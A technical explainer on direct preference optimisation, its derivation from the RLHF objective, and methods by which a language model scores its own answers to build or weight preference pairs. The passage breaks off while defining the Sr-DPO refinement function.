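# Direct preference optimisation with preference data the model judges itself, compared with RLHF

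## How RLHF and direct preference optimisation use preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with the one a judge found better marked chosen and the other marked rejected. Training shifts the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. A group at Stanford University published DPO in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and others were already using to turn text predictors into assistants.

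In early work, people judged which answer in a preference pair was better. Later, strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 took over much of the judging. In another family of methods, known as self-judging, the model being trained judges its own answers. What those judgments could add depends on how RLHF and DPO already use a preference pair and what information they leave unused.

### The RLHF pipeline

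Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI made GPT-3, its large model at the time, better at the second task, producing InstructGPT.

The team hired about 40 contractors. It fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Further training starts from the resulting model. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, and the trained model must not differ too much from it.

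Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 preference pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the next network overfit after a single pass. The team prevented this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so any single label in such a dataset is a noisy measure of what people in general would prefer.

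To get from pairs to scores, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

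Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If one answer scores 1 point higher, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. The derivation of DPO relies on the fact that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both changes nothing.

The reward model is a separate network that estimates the hidden score. Ouyang and colleagues took the fine-tuned language model, removed its output layer and trained it to produce a single number for a prompt and an answer. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises

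$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The team used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a language model of 175 billion, because training at the larger size could be unstable. In a test with five groups of labellers, reward models predicted the preferences of the people who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of a group left out of training 69.6% of the time. That is about as often as labellers agree with one another.

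Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human labels enter at this stage. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

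The KL divergence in the last term measures how much the two models' probabilities over answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards bad text that gets a high score, or towards repeating one high-scoring answer.

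The procedure worked. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. It is also heavy to run. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four networks in memory at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that PPO uses to estimate how much reward to expect. On top of that, every training step needs newly written answers. (For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers can train against that check instead. Preferences remain useful where quality is a matter of judgement.)

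### Deriving DPO from the same objective

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from the RLHF objective above and remove the separate reward model with a short algebraic derivation.

For any given reward function, the objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ and folding the reward into the logarithm turns the whole expression into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible model is that distribution:

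$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability, scaled up or down according to the reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and there are too many answers to compute it, so the formula on its own has little practical use.

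Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two language models and no reward model. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the labels gives the DPO loss:

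$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Papers on self-judging often use two terms from this formula, the implicit reward and the margin. The implicit reward of an answer is $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin, $m$, is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, and the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$.

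Direct preference optimisation is ordinary supervised training. Each pair needs four log-probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the frozen reference model. Training does not require generating new answers.

The change of variables also loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best model, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of such functions contains exactly one that takes the form of an implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation matches RLHF if both reach their optimum, but real training runs stop well short of it, so the two can still produce different models from the same pairs.

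### How hard each pair pushes

The gradient of the loss, meaning the direction and size of each training step, shows what DPO does with a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term in the large brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pair changes the model.

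Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6. The log-ratio difference is 10, the margin is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, and the weight is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. A difference of 10 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 22,000, but if each answer has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), it is an average change in log-probability of only about 0.025 per token.

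| Log-ratio difference | Margin at $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |

DPO gives a pair a large weight in the gradient when the implicit reward puts it in the wrong order, and almost no weight when the pair has a large positive margin. This weighting is necessary, because in the Stanford experiments a version without it could make the model degenerate.

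### Why a narrow and a wide quality gap look the same

The weight depends on how far the model has already moved on a pair, not on how much better the chosen answer is.

Two preference pairs might share a prompt asking for the boiling point of water at sea level and a clear, correct chosen answer. The rejected answer is correct but a little clumsy in one pair, and gives 80 °C in the other. Both pairs carry the same label, and the loss has no term that distinguishes a clumsy rejected answer from a false one. At the start of training the model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and both pairs have weight 0.5 in the gradient. If each pair later reaches a log-ratio difference of 10, both weights fall to 0.27.

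Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Alignment of Language Models via Quality-Aware Self-Refinement*, formalise the complaint that DPO's training objective treats all preference pairs equally. If the true quality gap is larger in one pair than in another, the trained model should imply a higher probability that the chosen answer wins in that pair. They expect equal treatment to do harm when the chosen answer is barely better or the rejected one is not really bad, since DPO then trains the model to avoid an acceptable answer.

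Bradley-Terry can in principle recover the size of the gap between two answers from how often judges prefer one to the other. If 80% of judges prefer one answer, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.4, and if 99% prefer it, at about 4.6. This requires many independent votes per pair, but preference datasets usually hold only one verdict per pair, which makes the observed frequency 100% whatever the size of the gap. The size is then lost for the individual pair, though a model may still learn something about gap sizes from many similar pairs with mixed labels.

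One-sided labels cause a second difficulty. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that when one answer always wins, no finite margin minimises the loss. The ideal DPO solution then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference model stops working exactly where the labels look most certain. A true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. RLHF trains its reward model on the same labels with the same kind of loss, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit, so their scores stay finite and the penalty still works. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

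### IPO: a fixed target for the margin

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity policy optimisation (IPO). It replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared distance from a target. With $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, and leaving out a constant factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

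At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target for the log-ratio difference is 5, which corresponds to a margin of one half. The pair from the earlier example has a difference of 10, which is above the target. DPO would keep increasing that difference, with weight 0.27, while IPO would reduce it towards 5.

The evidence in the original paper comes from toy problems with two to four possible answers and no language model. In the simplest, the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one always wins. DPO gives the winner a probability of 1 for every value of $\beta$, while IPO gives it 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$. IPO therefore restores the effect of the penalty, though at $\beta = 0.1$, a common value for DPO, the two methods give similar probabilities on this problem.

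IPO sets its target relative to the reference model's log-probability gap between the two answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, a model that fits the IPO loss perfectly will still rank it above the chosen one. For example, if the target is 5 and the reference model puts the rejected answer ahead by 8 in log-probability, the rejected answer is still ahead by 3 when the loss reaches its minimum.

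More to the point, every pair has the same target. IPO limits how far a pair can push, but the clumsy answer and the false one still get identical treatment. (The initials are a trap for readers. *IPO* (2025) uses them for an unrelated method that reads preferences off a model's own likelihoods.)

### Whose answers, and whose verdicts

RLHF and DPO also differ in the answers they learn from. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF uses on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current version of the model, which writes new ones at every step. Basic DPO is offline and trains on a fixed set of pairs, which may come from another model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling answers from the reference model and having people label them, but they expect most users to reuse public datasets. If the model that generated the dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model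 on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the text in the pairs. Even if the match is good at the start, the model changes during training, so the fixed pairs come to contain answers it would no longer write. Its new answers would have to be judged before DPO could train on them.

One dataset and two benchmarks turn up again and again in this work:

- UltraFeedback, which *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced and used for training reward models, is a large and varied set of preference data with scores from GPT-4.
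- AlpacaEval 2 has a language model compare the answers of the model under test with those of a baseline, and reports a win rate that a regression corrects for differences in length.
- MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions on subjects from writing and role-play to mathematics and coding, usually with a strong language model as judge.

The model judges in these benchmarks approximate human preferences fairly well, within limits. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length because models could raise their win rate by writing more. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. The wording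 of the judge's instructions also affects the results. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, people preferred the DPO version 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 47% of the time with a plain prompt and 54% with one that also asked for concision. A gain of a few points from a single model judge is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

UltraFeedback suggests recovering the missing quality gap by having a stronger model score both answers and using the difference. These scores may reflect knowledge that the model in training lacks. However, this method requires access to a stronger model, which Yu and colleagues note is not always practical.

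In self-judging, the model being trained supplies the preference judgements instead. Some researchers use these judgements to adjust the loss, so that a pair with a wide gap between its answers counts differently from a pair with a narrow one, as in the Sr-DPO method of Yu and colleagues. Others use them to filter out doubtful pairs or correct labels that look wrong. Still others create new pairs by having the model write several answers to a prompt and then rank them.

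All three depend on the model's ability to recognise a better answer, even when it would not have written one. Yu and colleagues assume that even fairly weak language models have some of this ability. A misconception that makes an answer worse can also make the model misjudge it, and there is no outside judge to catch the error. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues listed as an open question whether a DPO model could label its own data and so use prompts without human labels. The answer depends first on how good a quality score one can get from the model.

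## Getting a quality score from the model itself

Researchers use five main ways to get a quality score from a language model. In one, the model writes out a grade. The other four compute a number from the probabilities the model assigns to text. This takes only a few forward passes. A forward pass is a single run of the network over a text that gives the probability of every token given the tokens before it. Writing a judgement takes far more computation, because the model needs a new pass for each token it writes.

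### A written grade

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Meta's Llama 2 70B grade its own answers out of five. Their prompt adds up points, one for each criterion that the answer meets:

1. Relevance: the answer gives some information related to the question, even if it is incomplete.
2. Coverage: it deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. Usefulness: it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
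4. Clarity: it is direct, comprehensive and well organised, and it reads as the work of an AI assistant.
5. Expertise: it fits the question closely, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

The prompt then asks for a justification of up to 100 words, followed by the total. The model can therefore use the justification when it chooses the total. The same answer can get different grades on different attempts, so the team sampled three judgements per answer and averaged the scores. Each preference pair therefore requires six written judgements.

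To give such a grade, a model must follow a long instruction and finish in the right format. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to do this using examples. They took answers that people had ranked in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and had a fine-tuned model judge them. They kept only the judgements whose scores matched the order of the human ranking, which left 1,630 training examples. A model can grade without this training, but the training improved its judging.

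The scale is coarse. So many answers received a 4 that the team removed some of those examples to make the training set less skewed. When two answers get the same average, the method discards the pair. Averaging three grades allows steps of a third of a point, which separates some answers, but the average still shows little about how much better one answer is than another. The fourth point in the prompt partly rewards the style of an AI assistant, and the closing instruction tells the model to use web search, which it did not have.

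### The implicit reward

The implicit reward from the DPO derivation, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, can also score answers outside the training set. Scoring a pair of answers takes four forward passes. DPO already runs these passes for the pairs it trains on, so scoring those pairs takes no extra compute.

The model must already have had preference training, because every implicit reward starts at zero. A developer therefore needs some labelled pairs first, and the implicit reward can then score new answers based on what the model learned from those pairs.

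### The probability of "yes"

*IPO*, the 2025 paper that is unrelated to identity policy optimisation, describes a score that needs no preference training. A template presents the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is helpful and correct, and requests a single word, Yes or No. The score comes from the probabilities of those two words at the first position of the model's reply:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

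Dividing by the sum removes the effect of any probability that the model puts on other words. Scoring each answer takes one forward pass. The score is continuous, so exact ties are rare. In one example from the paper, a correct Python function for Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67, and a version with one wrong starting value scored 0.35.

The model has to understand the question and answer it in one word. Smaller models are sensitive to the wording, and the team wrote separate templates for chat, code, mathematics and safety. When the team deliberately mixed up the templates, the average accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 78% to 58%, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 56% to 21%. Models specialised in mathematics did worse than general ones. The paper suggests this is because their training favours long chains of reasoning over one-word replies.

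### A good-answer prompt and a bad-answer prompt

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, avoid asking the model for a verdict at all. They measure how much more likely an answer becomes when the prompt calls for a good answer instead of a bad one. With $p_+$ for the good-answer prompt and $p_-$ for the bad-answer prompt, the score of a pair is

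$$R(x,y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid p_-, x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid p_-, x)}$$

A positive value favours $y_1$. For harmlessness, for instance, one prompt introduces the answer as a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and the other as an "illegal, unethical, toxic response". The model processes each answer once with each prompt, so each pair requires four forward passes.

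The justification works token by token. Suppose a user writes that they hate their teacher, and the reply so far is "That is". The next word could be "good" or "not". The model should give "good" a higher probability under the bad-answer prompt than under the good-answer prompt, and the reverse should hold for "not". Liu and colleagues assume that the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two prompts tracks how much the token improves or worsens the answer. Adding up the logarithms of these ratios over all tokens then gives the quality of the whole answer, plus a term that depends only on the question. Subtracting the second answer's score from the first's cancels that term.

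The method requires no skill at grading, only that the two prompts change how the model writes. Each pair of prompts measures a single attribute, such as harmlessness or helpfulness, so a developer who cares about several attributes needs several pairs of prompts. (Sr-DPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, also reads a score from answer probabilities with an added prompt.)

### The plain log-probability

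The simplest score is the log-probability of the answer itself:

$$s(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The summed log-probability of an answer's tokens takes one forward pass per answer, and any language model can supply it. But it measures how typical the answer is of the model's own writing rather than its quality, so a common misconception in common words can easily score higher than a correct answer in unusual ones. Long answers also tend to score lower, because every token adds a negative number to the sum. The standard remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens.

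Unlike this score, the implicit reward and the contrastive prompts both subtract a second log-probability for the same answer. The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, and the contrastive prompts subtract the log-probability under the bad-answer prompt. Features that are merely typical of the answer raise both terms, so their effect largely cancels.

### One pair scored in all five ways

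Take the question "Why does pasta take longer to cook on a high mountain?" and two answers. Answer A, with 35 tokens, explains that lower air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature, so the pasta cooks in cooler water. Answer B, with 20 tokens, claims that cold mountain air keeps the water from reaching 100 °C for longer. It sounds plausible and is wrong. All the numbers in this table are invented:

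| Score | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (wrong) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grade, mean of three | 4, 4, 4: mean 4 | 5, 4, 3: mean 4 | Tie |
| Implicit reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.1 × (−42 + 46) = 0.4 | 0.1 × (−30 + 33) = 0.3 | A by 0.1 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75 | 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.36) = 0.55 | A by 0.20 |
| Good prompt minus bad prompt | −40 + 47 = 7 | −31 + 33 = 2 | A by 5 |
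| Plain log-probability | −42 | −30 | B by 12 |

The written grade is the same for both answers, so the pair is dropped from the training data. Unlike the other probability scores, the plain log-probability would mark the wrong answer, B, as chosen, only because B is shorter. Dividing by length reverses the result, since A scores −1.2 per token and B scores −1.5.

Implicit-reward gaps and contrastive scores are on different scales. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an implicit-reward gap of 0.1 means only a 52% chance that A is better. A contrastive score of 5 is also weak evidence, despite being a much larger number. On a dataset about harmful requests, Liu and colleagues compared their score with GPT-4's verdicts on answers that Llama 2 7B had written with the two prompts. GPT-4 preferred the answer from the good prompt only 35% of the time when the score was between 0 and 10, and 80% of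 the time when it was above 30.

### How often the scores match the labels

The usual measure of a judge is its accuracy on preference pairs, which is how often it ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. The figures below come from different models and test sets, so only large differences between rows are informative.

| Score | Models and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
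| Written grade | Eight instruction-tuned models, RewardBench | 17–50%, with ties as errors |
| Implicit reward | Six models of 1–8 billion parameters, UltraFeedback test set | 65% on average |
| Probability of "yes" | The same eight models as for the written grade, RewardBench | 60–78% |
| Good and bad prompts | Llama 2 7B, its own answers | 79% |
| Good and bad prompts | Llama 2 7B, answers from a public dataset | 51% |
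| Plain log-probability | Preference-tuned models, common datasets | Mostly below 60% |

The first and third rows come from *IPO*, which tested models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. The written grade did worse than chance on every model, averaging about 31% against 72% for the probability of "yes". Much of that gap is probably due to ties, because the models often gave both answers the same grade and *IPO* counts a tie as wrong. A developer who discards tied pairs loses data but does not train on wrong labels, so the comparison makes the written grade look worse than it would be in use. The tested models also lacked the training in judging that Yuan and colleagues gave theirs.

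A stronger model reduces the difference but does not eliminate it. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 54% with written grades and 83% with the probability of "yes". When it was given both answers at once and picked the better one, it reached 81%. In mathematics, this direct comparison was clearly ahead, at 73% against 60%.

The yes-probabilities may be less accurate than they look. The team chose its templates by testing them on 50 items from each category of RewardBench, then reported results on the same benchmark. The mathematics results are also strange, because Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest model in the comparison, scored 88% while the much larger Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 56%. On RM-Bench, which is built around subtle errors and differences of style, the Llama model fell to 48% in mathematics and the Qwen model scored 58%. The Llama model had probably picked up on some surface feature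 that separated good from bad solutions in RewardBench. For comparison, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 96% in mathematics on RewardBench and 65% on RM-Bench.

Liu and colleagues tested their contrastive score against human labels on harmlessness. On Llama 2 7B's own answers, the score agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, while asking the same model to choose between the answers in writing gave 57% agreement. Even Llama 2 70B reached only 66% with a written choice. On answers from the original public dataset, the contrastive score was no better than guessing. They conclude that it works only on text from the model itself. They argue that answers from other sources differ in many ways besides harmlessness, and that those differences also change the probabilities under the two prompts.

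The 79% also needs some caution, because one answer in each pair came from the good-answer prompt and the other from the bad-answer prompt, and the score compares those same two prompts. The score is therefore well suited to detecting which prompt produced which answer, whatever their quality. However, in a further test where both answers came from the same prompt, GPT-4's agreement still rose with the score, so the score also reflects some real difference in quality.

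Plain log-probability has the weakest record as a quality score. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured how often models give the chosen answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Most models did so less than 60% of the time on common preference datasets, even though their preference training aimed to produce this ordering.

### Why implicit rewards judge new answers less well

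A reward model and an implicit reward can be trained from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. Two studies compared them as judges, and both found the implicit reward less reliable in most conditions.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared separate reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds on three preference datasets, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two performed about equally well, with the reward model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, the reward model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

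These few points had a noticeable effect on training. Lin and colleagues first trained a small Google Gemma model with DPO, which gave a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. They then trained it for two more rounds on new answers, judged by either the implicit reward or a separate reward model. The win rate rose to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the reward model. This is one small model on one benchmark, but the reward model's advantage is consistent with the accuracy results.

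Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a less uniform pattern. They trained six models on UltraFeedback and measured accuracy on three kinds of answers:

| Test answers | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test set | 75% | 65% |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

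The implicit reward was worse on ordinary and reworded chat answers but better when the subject changed altogether. Lin and colleagues tested mainly on other chat and summarisation data, which may be why they did not see this advantage. The two studies' results also differ on ordinary held-out pairs, where Lin and colleagues found no difference and the other study found a gap of ten points.

The explanation from Razin and colleagues starts with how each score uses the text. A reward model turns the prompt and the whole answer into a vector of numbers, $h$, and multiplies it by learned weights. If those vectors stay fixed, one training step on a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ changes the reward of some other answer $y$ in proportion to

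$$\langle h_{x,y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rangle$$

The reward rises if the vector of $y$ is more similar to the chosen answer's vector than to the rejected answer's. These vectors reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer also gets a higher reward, even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward depends on token probabilities, which must add up to one at each position. If training makes "yes" more likely at some point in a reply, "certainly" can become less likely there, even though it would mean the same thing. Raising the score of a good answer can therefore lower the scores of its paraphrases.

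In a controlled experiment, models learned from pairs in which the chosen reply agreed with a statement and the rejected reply disagreed. The reward model and the implicit reward both ranked all the original pairs correctly. On paraphrased replies, the reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward did so for only about 2% of pairs.

Lin and colleagues had mentioned another explanation, taken from earlier work, that a DPO model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. After training, the implicit reward correctly distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the reward model, but the DPO model could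 not produce any valid routes.

Their mathematical argument leads to the same conclusion. An implicit reward can score correct answers above wrong ones by a gap of $\delta$ without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the probability of a correct answer started at one in $10^{20}$, the model would still almost never write one. The difficulty of writing good answers may affect how DPO compares with RLHF, but it does not explain why the implicit reward is the weaker judge.

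When a model judges its own fresh answers to familiar kinds of question, those answers mostly contain familiar content in new wording. This resembles the paraphrase test more than a change of subject, so the implicit reward's advantage on mathematics and code is of limited help. Razin and colleagues also trained a version of the yes-probability on labelled pairs, and it handled rewording much as a reward model did. A developer who already has labelled pairs may therefore get a better judge by training the model to answer the yes-or-no question than by using the implicit reward.

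### Position, length and a preference for its own text

Model judges make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* measured the three best-known biases. Its judges are now old, so the sizes of these biases may be different in current models.

**Position.** A judge comparing two answers may favour the one in a particular place, often the first. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. The usual correction is to run each comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdicts differ, as Yuan and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 to compare their models. This doubles the number of judgements needed. Shuffling the order at random needs only one judgement per comparison and evens out the bias over a whole dataset, but individual verdicts remain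 just as unreliable. The five scores above are each based on one answer at a time, so this bias does not affect them.

**Length.** The same researchers padded answers by repeating list items in different words, which added length but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. To counter this bias, a developer can ask the judge to value concision, adjust the scores statistically for length, or compare only answers of similar length. The plain log-probability is biased towards short answers, so penalising long answers would make that bias worse.

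A model acting as judge may favour its own text. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish the bias. The standard remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, but then the model is no longer judging itself. When both answers come from the model in training, though, any preference for its own style should affect them about equally. The risk is greatest when the model compares its own answer with one from another source, such as a public dataset, and when the score is the plain log-probability, which measures how likely the model would be to write the answer.

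### Testing a judge before training

Developers cannot predict from these published accuracies how well a particular model will judge a particular set of answers, but they can get a reasonable estimate before training starts from a few hundred human-labelled pairs. Yuan and colleagues set aside 541 examples for this purpose, with an average of nearly three human-ranked answers per question.

The answers in the sample should come from the model that will do the judging, on the same kinds of prompts that training will use. This matters because the contrastive score would have got 51% in a test on public data but 79% in a test on the model's own answers. People should label the pairs without seeing the model's scores. Comparing several templates takes a separate set of pairs, because the template that does best on the test sample will look better there than it really is.

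The sample size limits how precisely a judge's accuracy can be measured. If a judge gets 70 of 100 pairs right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. With the same score on 500 pairs, the range shrinks to between 66% and 74%. A more efficient way to compare two judges is to run both on the same pairs and look only at those where they differ. If they differ on 80 pairs, and one is right on 50 of these and the other on 30, a difference that large would be unusual if the two were equally good.

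The developer needs to decide in advance how to score ties. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer, which is what a coin toss would give on average. If the developer plans to discard tied pairs, reporting the share of ties and the accuracy on the remaining pairs separately is more informative. It also helps to have at least two people label each pair. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed only 73% of the time, so a judge that matches a single person's labels 70% of the time may have little room to improve.

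Overall accuracy can hide a simple bias, such as a preference for longer answers. A judge that is right on 65% of pairs is of little use if always choosing the longer answer would also be right on 65%. Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one can reveal this bias. If a method always marks the top-graded answer as chosen, accuracy at the top of the scale matters most, so Yuan and colleagues also checked how often answers with a perfect 5 were the ones that people had ranked first. A judge's accuracy can change during training, so the labelled sample is worth keeping for later checks.

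If the score is meant to weight pairs as well as order them, the developer also needs to check in the sample whether people agree with the judge more often when the gap between the two scores is large. The developer can sort the pairs into bands by the size of the gap and compute the rate of agreement in each band. If the rate is about the same in every band, the size of the gap carries no usable information, and a loss that relies on it would only add noise.

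## Adjusting the loss by judged quality (Sr-DPO and Sr-IPO)

DPO can account for how much better the chosen answer is by subtracting an offset from the margin in its loss. A pair with a large offset needs a larger margin before its weight in the gradient falls, so it keeps changing the model for longer. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, take the offset from an outside score, such as a human rating. Yu and colleagues compute it with the model being trained. They apply this offset to DPO and IPO, and call the resulting methods self-refined DPO (Sr-DPO) and self-refined IPO (Sr-IPO).

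### The refinement function

The offset comes from computing the implicit-reward margin a second time, with an instruction in front of the question. The instruction opens with "Please generate a response with a usefulness rating of 100 out of 100", asks for a harmless response and explains the scale. The model doesn't write a new answer or give a rating. It only processes the two existing answers again, as if they were replies to the longer prompt. With $p$ for the instruction, the refinement function is

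$$\Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid p, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid p, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid p, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid p, x)}$$

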